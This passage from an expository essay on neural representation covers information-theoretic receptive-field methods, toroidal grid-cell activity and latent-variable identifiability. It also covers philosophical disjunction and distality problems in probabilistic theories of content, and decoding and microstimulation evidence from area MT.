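The next step is to make two histograms of x, one for all the patches and one for the patches that led to a spike. If the neuron's firing has nothing to do with x, the histograms will look the same. The information that a spike carries about x measures how much they differ:

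I(v) = Σ P(x|spike) log₂ [P(x|spike) / P(x)]

For example, if x is high for half of all patches but for 90 per cent of those that led to a spike, I(v) is 0.53 bits per spike. A computer then repeatedly adjusts the 900 weights to maximize I(v).

Finally, the researcher compares the best I(v) with the total information per spike, which can be estimated by repeating the same stimuli many times, much as in the direct method. If one direction accounts for less than the total information, the researcher searches again with two directions at once, and keeps increasing the number until another direction adds no information.

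Sharpee and colleagues tested this on simulated neurons whose true direction they knew. With about 50,000 spikes from a model of a simple V1 cell, the recovered direction had an overlap of 0.92 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The older method, which averages the patches that preceded spikes and corrects for correlations between pixels, gave an overlap of only 0.14, even with unlimited data. For a simulated auditory neuron, the recovered direction was almost the same with English and Russian prose, although the two recordings had different statistics. If a real neuron's direction changed with the stimuli, that could be a sign of adaptation.

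Correlated stimuli still cause problems. Neighbouring points in natural scenes tend to have similar brightness, so even a direction chosen at random was likely to account for 60 per cent of the information. If a neuron depends on two directions and the researcher looks for only one, the search can settle on a direction that gives weight to pixels irrelevant to the neuron. Searching for enough directions at once avoids this error, but it recovers only the plane that contains them. For a simulated cell that depended on two directions, the method found rotated versions of them that carried as much information. Sharpee and colleagues accept that any such combination is an equally valid description.

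The method improves on trying one label after another because the researcher doesn't have to name orientation or contrast in advance. But the researcher still has to choose a list of coordinates, here the brightness of each pixel, and the method searches only weighted sums of them. Without some such restriction, the search could return the complete stimulus. The number of dots on a screen isn't a weighted sum of brightness values if the dots vary in size, so the method couldn't return number as a single direction. Even replacing brightness with its logarithm would change which variables count as directions.

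### Rings and toruses

Other methods start from the neural activity and use the stimulus only at the end. If a population encodes a single angle, the cloud of points representing its responses should lie near a closed loop. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) calls the number of independent variables needed to describe such a cloud its *intrinsic dimension*, and the variables themselves *latent variables*. A loop has an intrinsic dimension of one, however much it twists through the space of responses.

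The clearest example comes from head-direction cells, each of which fires when an animal faces a particular way. In recordings from the thalamus of mice looking for food in an open arena, the population's activity forms a ring when each moment is plotted as a point. Researchers can fit a closed curve through the points, mark off equal distances along it and read an angle for each moment from the nearest point on the curve. This angle closely follows the direction of the mouse's head. In one half-hour session, it accounted for about 94 per cent of the shared variation between neurons, compared with about 75 per cent for the measured head direction. The difference may arise because the mouse's internal sense of direction is sometimes wrong or because the cameras measured its head direction inaccurately.

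*Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* reports rings in mice both when they are awake and during rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep. In the prefrontal cortex, the same approach uncovered a variable that nobody had listed in advance, which the researchers named "trajectory phase". This is an advantage over decoding, which can only test variables that someone has thought of.

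A ring in the population's activity rules out many variables that don't repeat, such as running speed. It leaves circular variables, including head direction, the bearing of a distant landmark, the phase of the animal's stride, and a grating's orientation and direction of drift. If a population were sensitive only to orientation, its activity would go round the ring twice each time the direction of drift went round once, but a researcher would need a record of the direction to know this.

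The name "head direction" comes from comparing the ring with the measured angle. Researchers also need that comparison to decide which point on the ring is north and which direction is clockwise. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* describes a "virtual" heading that drifts during REM sleep, when the system is disconnected from the outside world. It is reasonable to call this a heading because the same activity followed the real head while the mouse was awake.

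Each grid cell in the entorhinal cortex fires at many places, which form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Grid cells with the same spacing and orientation belong to a *module*. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 cells in three rats and identified six modules with 66 to 189 grid cells each. They found that a module's activity lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

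To test for this shape, the researchers reduced each module's activity to six dimensions and imagined a ball around every point. As the balls grow, they merge, and holes appear in the merged shape and later fill in. Holes that last over a wide range of ball sizes probably reflect the shape of the data and not noise. A torus has one connected piece, two circular holes and one enclosed cavity. In all six modules, these four features lasted longer than anything in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data, made by shifting each cell's spikes in time. The torus also appeared in five modules during REM sleep and four during slow-wave sleep.

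*Hexagons all the way down* models a module whose combined activity repeats at regular intervals across the floor. Places one or more whole intervals apart produce the same response, so they belong to the same response group. If we cut out one repeating tile of the floor and join its opposite edges, where the responses match, we get a torus, even though the floor itself is flat. From this module's activity alone, we could tell where in a tile the rat was but not which tile it was in, so "position" is too specific a name for what one module encodes.

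Gardner and colleagues found that the cells' spikes carried more information about position on the torus than about position on the floor in five of the six modules in the open arena, and in four of six on a wheel-shaped track. A description taken from the neurons' activity has an advantage here because it can follow that activity even when the activity misrepresents the rat's location.

The analysis relied partly on labels. Gardner and colleagues identified the grid cells from maps of where each cell fired, and they initially set aside those that also followed head direction. When they analysed a class of cells that contained most of these directional cells, they found a circle that matched head direction. The shape they found therefore depended on which neurons they chose, and they used the rat's position and direction to guide that choice.

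Later work also finds the torus but makes it harder to interpret. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* found it in head-fixed mice running on a wheel. The torus stayed the same across sessions, but its alignment with the virtual track shifted when the experimenters changed the contrast or the relation between running and movement along the track. A point on the torus therefore didn't always correspond to the same place on the track. The same study found a circle in cells that respond to boundaries and another in head-direction cells, so a circle alone doesn't reveal which kind of cell produced it. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, conclude that rhythmic neural activity plays a key role in making the torus appear, which suggests that the shape doesn't depend only on where the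 animal is when the cells fire.

Another analysis found that activity in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex of mice had an intrinsic dimension of about three. According to the 2021 review, two of the dimensions matched the space the mice were moving through. The method could detect the third dimension but not identify it.

### What the responses can identify

Mathematicians call a latent variable *identifiable* if enough data would determine it, perhaps up to a harmless change such as a change of units. Without further assumptions, a latent variable is unlikely to be identifiable from responses alone. Suppose one model describes the average response as a function h of a latent variable z. A second model could use k(z) as its variable, where k is any invertible function, and a response function that first undoes k and then applies h. The two models predict exactly the same responses. *Identifiability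 of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) notes that no data-based procedure can distinguish models that predict the same distribution. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026), which concerns gene activity, likewise describes exact recovery as generally impossible without additional assumptions.

Researchers therefore restrict the models they consider, and stronger restrictions leave less undetermined:

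| What remains undetermined | Example of two descriptions that fit equally well |
|---|---|
| Any invertible function of all the variables together | An image and its encrypted version |
| A linear mixture and a shift | Two action values, or their sum and difference |
| The order of the variables and a separate invertible function of each | Speed, or the logarithm of speed |
| The order, scale and starting point of each variable | Temperature in Celsius or in Fahrenheit |

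*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, observation alone identifies the latent variables up to a linear mixture and a shift. Interventions on individual variables leave only their order, scale and shift undetermined. If an experimenter could raise the value an animal's brain assigns to one action without affecting the value of the other, only one variable would change in a description based on the two action values, but both would change in a description based on their sum and difference.

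This is a substantial gain, but the experimenter has to know that the intervention affects just one latent variable. By the same reasoning, an intervention that changed only the difference between the action values would favour the sum and difference. *Auxiliary variables*, which researchers record alongside the responses, offer another solution. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026), a review that calls identifiability a central challenge, recommends models that use them, but researchers have to choose those variables too.

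*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) examines when training alone leads a network to recover the variables behind its inputs. In the paper's model, a few latent variables generate each input, and the network learns to predict a label related to them. If the network has at least as many units as there are independent combinations of latent variables relevant to the labels, the part of its activity that affects its predictions is a linear mixture of the latent variables. With fewer units, the best solution is generally a nonlinear distortion of these variables.

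Zhou and Klindt need further assumptions for each unit to match a single latent variable. These include exactly as many units as latent variables, no negative values and a preference for low activity. Simulations agreed with the theory, but recovery became much worse when the latent variables could be negative. Zhou and Klindt also examined neurons in the visual cortex of two macaques that had seen the same 3,200 images. The theory suggests that a neuron that responds to one clear concept should have a close match in the other animal. The correlations were in the predicted direction but weak, at 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant.

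*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) proves a similar result for language models. If the concepts behind a model's activations are sparse and linearly related to those activations, and some further conditions hold, the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale. A researcher could then see how each recovered variable rose and fell, but would still have to compare the variables with the text to name them.

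All of these theorems assume that a true set of latent variables exists. In a simulation it does, because the programmer defined it. Zhou and Klindt think the largest gap in their account is whether such a set exists in the real world, and they suggest that this may be a philosophical question that neither data nor theory will settle.

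## The disjunction and distality problems in probabilistic theories of content

Zhou and Klindt wondered whether the world contains a true set of variables for a network or a brain to recover. Philosophers have worked since the 1980s on the related question of what makes a brain state mean *dog* when so many other things occur with dogs. Some of their theories use only causes and probabilities, the same probabilities neuroscientists use to calculate mutual information. If one of these theories worked, researchers could measure the probabilities and calculate what a response stands for.

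### Certainty and a learning period

On Dretske's definition, a signal carries the information that something is a dog only if the signal makes this certain. Dretske gives three reasons for not accepting a lower probability, such as 0.9. First, a signal could then carry the information that an animal is a dog (probability 0.91) and that it is brown (also 0.91), but not that it is a brown dog, which might have a probability of only 0.83. Second, information could be lost along a chain. If C gives B a probability of 0.91 and B gives A a probability of 0.91, C may still give A a probability below 0.9. Third, any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and would weaken the tie between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones can't know without looking that it is red. The philosopher Patrick Suppes replied in *Probability and information* that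 requiring certainty was a mistake, though not one that ruined the general plan.

Few signals are certain in every possible circumstance. The spring in a fuel gauge could break, for example. Dretske treats background conditions, such as the spring being intact, as fixed and gives their failure a probability of zero. He admits that the choice of what to fix is partly pragmatic. An experimenter makes a similar choice when deciding which stimuli to show.

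Dretske's requirement of certainty leaves no room for error, so he added a learning period. A teacher trains someone to tell dogs from foxes and stuffed dogs, in good light and with a clear view. By the end, only dogs trigger the learner's state in those conditions, and this fixes its content as *dog*. If a distant fox triggers the state a week later, the resulting belief is false.

Jerry Fodor objected that the same fox would also have triggered the state a minute before the training ended. The training therefore connected the state to *dog or distant fox* just as well as to *dog*. Appealing to the teacher's intention that the state be for dogs would explain the content of one mind by the content of another, and the theory was supposed to explain content without assuming any. Fodor also doubted that there is a principled point at which learning stops (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

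If only the animals that actually appeared during training matter, as Dretske could insist, then one distant fox on the last afternoon would have permanently changed the state's meaning, and no later fox could have caused a mistake.

### The strongest link

Later theories compared probabilities instead of requiring certainty. *The Best Test Theory of Extension* (Rupert, 1999) holds that a mental term refers to the kind of thing with the highest *success rate* for that term. If horses have caused someone to think of anything on 100 occasions, and the term *t* was among the results on 45 of them, the success rate of horses for *t* is 0.45. Perhaps only 5 per cent of a person's *horse* thoughts come from horses, because most come from conversation or from other thoughts. But when a horse causes a thought, the thought is nearly always *horse*, whereas a cow causes that thought only occasionally,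 in the dark. The term therefore refers to horses, and a *horse* thought caused by a cow is a mistake.

A term refers to the kind that triggers it at the highest rate, even if that rate is low. Rupert discusses a female animal that fails to recognise nine out of ten males of her own species, and argues that her term can still refer to them if no other kind triggers it more efficiently. The theory covers only natural kinds and simple terms whose reference doesn't depend on the person's other intentions, such as an infant's term for objects. This excludes *dog or distant fox*, which isn't a natural kind. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" might trigger a child's *pig* thoughts more efficiently than pigs do. If such questions form a kind, *pig* would refer to the question.

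Marius Usher, in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), used comparisons in both directions. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, write them as follows for a state R and a thing S:

P(R|S) > P(R|S′) for every other thing S′

P(S|R) > P(S|R′) for every other state R′

The comparison between states prevents a general *mammal* state from meaning *dog*, even if dogs trigger it more often than any other mammal does, because the *dog* state is a better sign of a dog. It also prevents any two states from having the same content. Artiga and Sebastián object that a visual network and an auditory one may both represent the path of the same object. Population codes raise the same problem if one applies the theory to single neurons, since thousands of V1 neurons may represent the same orientation.

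The quantity behind these comparisons, which Usher calls mutual information, is the logarithm of P(R|S)/P(R) for a single state and a single thing. The mutual information that neuroscientists usually report is an average of such terms over all states and things. Eliasmith (2005) uses the averaged version, treating it as a measure of how strongly two changing quantities depend on each other. On this proposal, a state refers to the set of causes on which it depends most strongly across all stimulus conditions. Researchers could tabulate neural activity against features of the environment to discover what the activity refers to, instead of stipulating its referent.

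### Dogs, foxes and an error rate

Suppose 10 per cent of scenes contain a dog, another 10 per cent contain a fox, and the rest contain neither. A brain state occurs in 90 per cent of the dog scenes and 1 per cent of the scenes with neither animal. The table compares two candidate contents when the state occurs in 20 per cent of the fox scenes and when it occurs in 30 per cent of them.

| | *Dog* (20%) | *Dog or fox* (20%) | *Dog* (30%) | *Dog or fox* (30%) |
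|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the state given the content | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Probability of the content given the state | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.297 | 0.260 | 0.278 | 0.293 |

The probability of the state given the content is higher for *dog* than for *dog or fox* in both cases. The probability for *dog or fox* is an average of those for dogs and foxes, so it can't exceed the higher of them. For the same reason, *dog in good light* would score higher than *dog* if good light made the state more likely, which is one reason to restrict such a theory to natural kinds. The probability of the content given the state instead favours broader contents. Every dog is a dog or a fox, so *dog or fox* is always at least as probable as *dog*, and *animal* would be more probable still.

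Mutual information has neither bias when the choice is between these two yes-or-no questions. It falls when a group mixes things that trigger the state at very different rates, so it is higher with foxes grouped with everything else if they rarely trigger the state, and higher with foxes grouped with dogs if they often do. The change occurs when foxes trigger the state about 27 per cent of the time.

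It is hard to believe that meaning could depend on a threshold like this. Suppose an animal's eyesight deteriorates until foxes trigger its *dog* state 30 per cent of the time instead of 20. The state would now mean *dog or fox*, so the animal's mistakes about foxes would become true beliefs just as it got worse at telling foxes from dogs. Some dependence on the error rate seems reasonable, because few people would insist that the state meant *dog* if foxes triggered it exactly as often as dogs did. But nothing about the animal changes at 27 per cent that would explain a sudden change of meaning.

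The number of foxes matters too. If foxes still trigger the state 30 per cent of the time but appear in only 2 per cent of scenes, *dog* again has the higher value, 0.328 bits against 0.326. The state's meaning would therefore depend on how many foxes live nearby, even if the animal reacted to each fox in the same way.

Artiga and Sebastián make a similar complaint using the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose that bees and droneflies each trigger a predator's state 60 per cent of the time, and that 60 per cent of these insects are droneflies. Most occurrences of the state are then responses to droneflies. But the predator leaves the insects alone, which makes sense only if the state means something like *bee* or *dangerous animal*. A bee is no more likely than a dronefly to trigger the state, so on Usher's theory the state can't mean *bee*. Artiga and Sebastián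 add that on theories of this type, killing some bees could change the content of a state. This is a good objection to average mutual information, as the case with fewer foxes shows, but not to comparing bees and droneflies as triggers, since killing bees wouldn't change how often a surviving bee triggers the state.

A low error rate isn't always an advantage. In *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, Roche and Sober compare two imaginary frogs in a place with flies and small metal pellets. One frog has a single state for *fly or pellet*, which is never wrong, and it eats both. The other has a state for each but sometimes confuses them. If pellets are five times as common as flies, and eating one does 40 times as much harm as a fly does good, the second frog is better off even if it misidentifies 40 per cent of each. Roche and Sober thus show that natural selection can favour states that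 are often wrong. They don't show how error rates fix content, because they assume what each state means.

If the theory also allows a variable with the values dog, fox and neither, the state carries more information about that variable than about *dog* or *dog or fox*. It carries 0.340 bits about the three-valued variable when foxes trigger it 20 per cent of the time and 0.352 bits when they trigger it 30 per cent of the time. Finer distinctions never reduce mutual information, so maximising it would also add breed, distance or lighting to the variable if any of these affected the state.

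Eliasmith considers a cat that someone mistakes for a dog. Across all conditions, the cat is most strongly linked to the person's *cat* state, so the *dog* state can't refer to it. This answer is reasonable if the person has a separate state for cats. But it doesn't change the figures of 0.278 and 0.293 bits, which depend only on how the *dog* state responds. Eliasmith would still need a reason to exclude *dog or fox* as a class.

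### Two tests for 240 hybrids

Roche and Sober asked whether any theory that uses only causes and probabilities could solve both the disjunction and the distality problem. To pass their disjunction test, a theory has to assign a state the content *dog*, rather than *dog or fox*, for at least one set of probabilities in which the state sometimes occurs with each animal. To pass their distality test, it has to assign the content *dog* for at least one causal chain that runs from some earlier cause to a dog, then to a retinal pattern, then to the state. Each link in the chain must raise the probability of the later ones, and given the pattern, the dog must make no further difference to the probability of the state. Passing either test means little because a single artificial example is enough, but failing one is a serious problem for a theory.

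They began with eight simple theories modelled loosely on those of Dretske, Rupert, Usher and Eliasmith. Two of the eight turned out to be equivalent.

| Condition for a state to have a content | Disjunction test | Distality test |
|---|---|---|
| The state makes the content certain | fails | fails |
| The content makes the state certain | passes | fails |
| Each makes the other more probable | passes | fails |
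| Given the state, the content is more probable than any rival | fails | passes |
| The state is more probable given the content than given any rival | passes | fails |
| The state raises the probability of the content by more than that of any rival | passes | fails |
| The content raises the probability of the state by more than any rival does | passes | fails |

No theory passes both tests. Roche and Sober then joined the conditions with "and" or "or" in every possible way and proved that all 240 resulting hybrids fail too. For example, adding conditions to the only theory that passes the distality test doesn't help, because that theory has already ruled out *dog* in favour of *dog or fox*.

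That theory passes because the distant object can be more common than the nearer cause. In Roche and Sober's example, the object is present on 25 per cent of occasions and the nearer cause on 15 per cent. Given that the state has occurred, the object is still more probable, at 68 per cent against 63. Dretske similarly suggested that a frog's state could indicate a fly without indicating which retinal pattern occurred, because a fly might produce any of several patterns. Roche and Sober point out that the state would still indicate that *one* of the patterns had occurred, so the distality problem returns with a disjunction of retinal patterns as the rival content.

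Roche and Sober also tried a theory based on average mutual information. It selects the variable about which the state carries the most information, and then the value of that variable whose probability the state raises by the largest factor. With foxes at 20 per cent, the state carries 0.340 bits about the variable with three values (dog, fox and neither) and 0.260 bits about the one with two (*dog or fox* and neither), so the theory selects the first. The state makes a dog 7.6 times as probable as before and a fox only 1.7 times, so the content is *dog*. The theory passes the disjunction test because the state never carries less information about a variable than about a coarser version of it. This is a weak kind of success, because the theory would also select *nearby dog* over *dog* if the state responded better to dogs at close range.

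The theory fails the distality test. Suppose that a doglike retinal pattern occurs in 90 per cent of scenes with a dog and 3 per cent of scenes without one, and that the state occurs in 99 per cent of scenes with the pattern and 1 per cent of scenes without it. If dogs again appear in 10 per cent of scenes, the state carries 0.462 bits about the pattern but only 0.278 about the dog. By the data processing inequality, the state cannot carry more information about the dog than about the pattern, whatever numbers we choose.

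Roche and Sober did find one measure that passes both tests:

P(X|B)² − P(X)²

Here B is the occurrence of the state and X is the candidate content. They don't recommend this measure, and they ask why one should square the probabilities instead of cubing them. The measure also passes the disjunction test only because of an oddity in their example, in which the state is *less* common than usual when the rival animal is present. They therefore propose a stricter test, in which both animals must make the state more probable.

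The measure always fails this test. Let a and b be the probabilities of a dog and a fox given the state, and let c and d be their probabilities beforehand. The score for *dog or fox* is

(a + b)² − (c + d)² = (a² − c²) + (b² − d²) + 2(ab − cd)

The first term on the right is the score for *dog*. If the state makes both animals more probable, the other two terms are positive, so *dog or fox* must score higher. With foxes at 20 per cent, the scores are 0.57 for *dog* and 0.83 for *dog or fox*. The same measure without the squares (sixth row of the table) also fails, because the rise in the probability of *dog or fox* is the sum of the rises for dogs and for foxes.

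Roche and Sober don't conclude that the approach is hopeless, and others have continued with it. *Greatest surprise reduction semantics* (Weissglass, 2020) offers an information-theoretic solution to the problems of misrepresentation and disjunction. Isaac (2018) tries to explain error through violations of ergodicity, roughly the assumption that long-run frequencies match probabilities. Explaining error alone would not solve the distality problem, since a state could misrepresent a retinal pattern just as it could misrepresent a dog.

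### Faces and the neurons before them

Artiga and Sebastián illustrate the distality problem with the fusiform face area. Suppose a network in this area fires strongly whenever someone sees a face, and a face is the most likely thing to be present when it fires. A neuroscientist would normally say the network represents faces. But signals from the eyes reach it through other neurons, including some in the thalamus, and its firing will usually depend more closely on their activity than on the face. A theory that says a network represents whatever its firing depends on most closely would therefore imply that this one represents another part of the brain.

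The mathematical argument applies to the complete pattern of earlier activity that carries information about faces to the network. Its conclusion might not be true of any single neuron in the thalamus, which would also respond to many things that aren't faces.

Eliasmith admitted that the simplest version of his theory leads to "a kind of solipsism". His final version excludes any cause that belongs to the computational description of the nervous system. Artiga and Sebastián reply that whether one brain state computes something from another may depend on what the states represent, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. The brain also represents some of its own states and the body's, which the exclusion would rule out. And the exclusion still allows intermediate causes outside the nervous system, such as the light travelling from the screen to the mouse's eye in the grating experiment.

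Rupert's restriction to natural kinds leads to a dilemma. If photons and types of neural activity count as natural kinds, they may have higher success rates than dogs or faces. If they don't count, the theory can't explain how anyone thinks about them. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that the function of a state might determine which cause it represents. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher argues that statistical relations and performance in categorization explain content better than functions do.

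Fodor's own theory replaced the strongest link with the most basic one. Foxes trigger the *dog* state only because dogs do, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes didn't, so the state means *dog*. This is an attractive answer to the disjunction problem, but the Stanford Encyclopedia reports several difficulties. If dogs trigger the state through a single retinal pattern, changing how dogs look would break their link with the state but leave the pattern's link intact. The pattern's link would then be more basic, and the state would mean the pattern. If there are many patterns, there may be no single link on which all the others depend. It is also unclear why foxes should trigger the state only because dogs do, unless the state already means *dog*.

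### Matching the two problems

Most of the rival variables in neuroscience have a counterpart in these theories. *Coextensive variables* arise in a region where all the spheres happen to be plastic, just as they do in a set of apples whose colour and ripeness always agree. Dretske can say that a state carries information about being spherical and not about being plastic, because the state would still occur if someone introduced a wooden sphere. But nobody has done that experiment, and the probabilities within the region don't support his prediction about it over the alternative.

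A *disjunctive* variable such as *dog or fox* corresponds to the coarser variables in a recording, such as which half of the range an orientation falls in. The unit in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars is an especially clear example. But disjunctive contents aren't always wrong. Artiga and Sebastián mention *metamers*, different mixtures of light that look the same colour because they affect the eye's three types of colour receptor in the same way. The brain state for that colour seems to represent all of these mixtures. If one mixture triggered the state slightly more often, a theory that picks the single strongest link would assign it only that mixture as its content.

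Variables *nearer in the causal chain*, such as the retinal image of a grating, correspond to the distality problem.

*Rescaled variables*, such as speed and its logarithm, have no obvious counterpart in the classical debate, whose standard examples are beliefs like *that's a dog*, which have no scale. Any particular speed and its logarithm are coextensive, but rescaling differs from other cases of coextension because the choice of scale affects the size of errors. Suppose a pattern moves at a speed of 10, and one response indicates a speed of 1 and another 25. The first response is closer in ordinary units, where the errors are 9 and 15. The second is closer on a logarithmic scale, because it is wrong by a factor of 2.5 instead of 10. This matters for Eliasmith's view that representations are better or worse instead of simply right or wrong, because which response is better depends on the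 scale.

### What complete data would leave open

Roche and Sober distinguish the question of what makes a state mean *fly* from the question of what counts as evidence that it does. Neuroscientists usually ask the second question and assume that the first has an answer.

One way to tell the questions apart is to imagine a researcher who knows the whole joint distribution of responses and the world, including how probable every response would be in every possible situation or experiment. If this knowledge would settle a disagreement, the problem is *missing evidence*. If not, more recordings of the same kind can't help. Either some further fact settles the disagreement, such as how the brain uses the response, or the content is *indeterminate*, meaning that nothing makes one answer correct.

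| Rival variables | Example | Would the joint distribution settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coextensive only in the experiment | Colour and ripeness in one set of apples | Yes, as to which one drives the response |
| Coextensive in every possible case | Equal sides and equal angles in a flat triangle | No |
| One includes the other | *Dog* and *dog or fox* | No |
| One nearer in the causal chain | A dog and its retinal pattern | No |
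| Rescaled | Speed and its logarithm | No |

The dog and fox example specified every relevant probability. It left open only whether to compare the candidates by the probability of the state, the probability of the content or mutual information. Someone who knew all the probabilities could still defend *dog* on the grounds that the animal is wrong about some foxes, or *dog or fox* on the grounds that it isn't.

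The apple example is partly a problem of missing evidence. The full distribution would show that the response depends on colour alone, but not whether the response still means *ripe* and so misrepresents red unripe apples. Colour is closer to the response in the causal chain than ripeness is, so this question is a version of the distality problem.

A statistical method can seem to solve the distality problem when it is compensating for a shortage of data. Roche and Sober compare causal models using the *Akaike information criterion*, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. The subtraction penalises complicated models, which tend to fit chance features of a small sample. In their example, a model in which flies cause a frog's state has one parameter, and a model in which ten different retinal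 patterns cause it has ten. If the fitted models give the data probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, their scores are −3.3 and −10.1, so the fly model ranks higher despite its worse fit.

Roche and Sober rightly offer this only as an answer to the question about evidence. The penalty stays the same as the data accumulate, but any consistent difference in fit grows. With five times as much data and the same average advantage per observation, the scores would be −12.5 for the fly model and −10.5 for the retinal model, so the fly model would no longer be preferred. A researcher could also replace the ten separate parameters with a single one for *any of these patterns*, removing most of the difference in complexity.

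Several disputes about real recordings arose mainly from missing evidence. With enough data from suitable experiments, researchers could distinguish action-value signals from slow drift, or a response to the number of dots from a response to fine detail in the image. But even complete data would not settle whether a neuron encodes number or the product of density and field area, or whether a population encodes two action values or their sum and difference.

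## Whether downstream use settles the content

When the probabilities don't favor one variable over another, a natural way to choose is to ask which one the rest of the brain uses. When someone sees a dog, a response in the visual cortex carries information about both the dog and its retinal image, but the person goes on to stroke or avoid the dog itself. On this view, the response stands for the dog because of its role in dealing with dogs.

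### Decoding and use

Neuroscientists often take successful decoding as evidence of what the brain represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this the *decoder's dictum* and argue that it is false. Its supporters usually rely on linear classifiers, which they consider biologically plausible. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier will use almost any difference between the experimental conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

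Their main example is orientation in V1. fMRI measures activity in blocks of tissue called voxels, which are typically more than 2 millimetres across. Voxels are too large to separate the columns of V1 neurons that prefer different orientations, yet classifiers can recover orientation from them. Researchers still disagree about how. The classifiers may be picking up small imbalances in the mix of columns within each voxel, larger biases in the way V1 maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the grating. The conclusion that V1 encodes orientation is correct, but the classifiers may have reached it using information that the brain does not use.

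Comparing decoding accuracies doesn't solve the problem. One fMRI study decoded motion with 86 per cent accuracy in V1 but only 65 per cent in the human counterpart of the middle temporal area (MT), which specialises in motion. Failure to decode a variable is also weak evidence that a region doesn't encode it. In monkeys, fMRI decoding failed to recover face identity from regions whose individual neurons represent it strongly.

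A decoder can also succeed when the brain represents the stimulus differently from how the experimenter describes it. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation that decoded a binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. Binary and decimal are two ways of labelling the same numbers.

An obvious improvement is to compare decoding with behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues describe a study in which people judged the category of a shape. Classifiers could recover the category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital complex, but when participants answered wrongly, decoding failed only in the lateral occipital complex. This suggests that activity there guided their answers. But a region can also carry information that only correlates with what the brain uses, or that later areas must transform before using.

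Ritchie and colleagues would prefer researchers to predict behaviour from the distances between neural responses. In studies of object recognition, people categorised a stimulus faster when the neural response to it lay further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard model of decision-making predicts. Other researchers compare the distances with people's judgements of similarity. This approach might distinguish a variable from a rescaled version of it, which mutual information can't do. If people judged speeds of 1 and 2 to be as different as speeds of 10 and 20, and the neural distances followed the same pattern, that would be a reason to say the population encodes the logarithm of speed. The approach couldn't distinguish colour from ripeness if they always changed together, because both would predict the same distances.

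### Stimulating a motion area

Cicmil and Krug (2015) point out in *Playing the electric light orchestra* that some neurons may carry information that later areas don't use. For example, some visual neurons respond consistently to differences between the two eyes' images that don't produce a coherent impression of depth. To find out whether the brain uses a signal, researchers can change the signal and see whether behaviour changes.

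In the best-known experiment of this kind, Salzman and other members of William Newsome's group stimulated area MT in monkeys. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) explain in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* that more than 90 per cent of MT neurons are selective for the direction of motion. Neurons that prefer the same direction lie together in columns, so a weak current can excite a group with similar preferences.

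In each trial, a monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while dots appeared in a circle elsewhere on the screen. Some dots moved together in one direction, and the rest appeared at random positions. The direction was either the preferred direction of the neurons near the electrode or its opposite. The monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two lights and received a drink if it was right. On a random half of the trials, the researchers applied a current of 10 microamps while the dots were visible.

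The current made the monkeys choose the neurons' preferred direction more often. Newsome and colleagues express this effect as the percentage of dots that would have had to move together to change the choices by the same amount. It was 7.7 per cent at one site and 20.1 per cent at another. At the second site, 10 per cent of the dots moving in the opposite direction with the current on would have produced about the same choices as 10 per cent moving in the preferred direction with the current off. These are large effects, given that in one session without stimulation a monkey needed only 6.1 per cent of the dots to move together to be right on 82 per cent of trials.

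The experimenters tested 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant effect at 30, of which 29 shifted choices towards the site's preferred direction. Two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart had opposite preferences, and stimulating them biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. The effect was much weaker or absent when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons didn't cover. The current probably didn't act on eye movements directly, because the positions of the two lights had no consistent relation to the direction of motion.

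Damage to MT had a matching effect. After the researchers destroyed a small part of MT on one side of a monkey's brain, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction in the opposite half of the visual field. It could still judge the orientation of faint gratings as well as before. The monkey recovered within a week, and another monkey partly recovered from the loss of all of MT on one side, so other pathways must also contribute.

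This is strong evidence that the monkeys used MT activity to judge the direction of motion, but weaker evidence that the activity encodes direction on the screen rather than on the retina. The monkeys kept their eyes still, so each direction on the screen always went with the same direction on the retina. A current that imitated the effect of one would also have imitated the effect of the other.

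Many MT neurons also respond to depth, which the brain can work out from small differences between the two eyes' images. In *Cortical area MT and the perception of stereoscopic depth*, DeAngelis, Cumming and Newsome (1998) warn that such neurons don't necessarily contribute to seeing depth. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* describes stimulation at 102 sites while monkeys judged direction. The size of the effect depended on how strongly the neurons at a site were tuned to depth.

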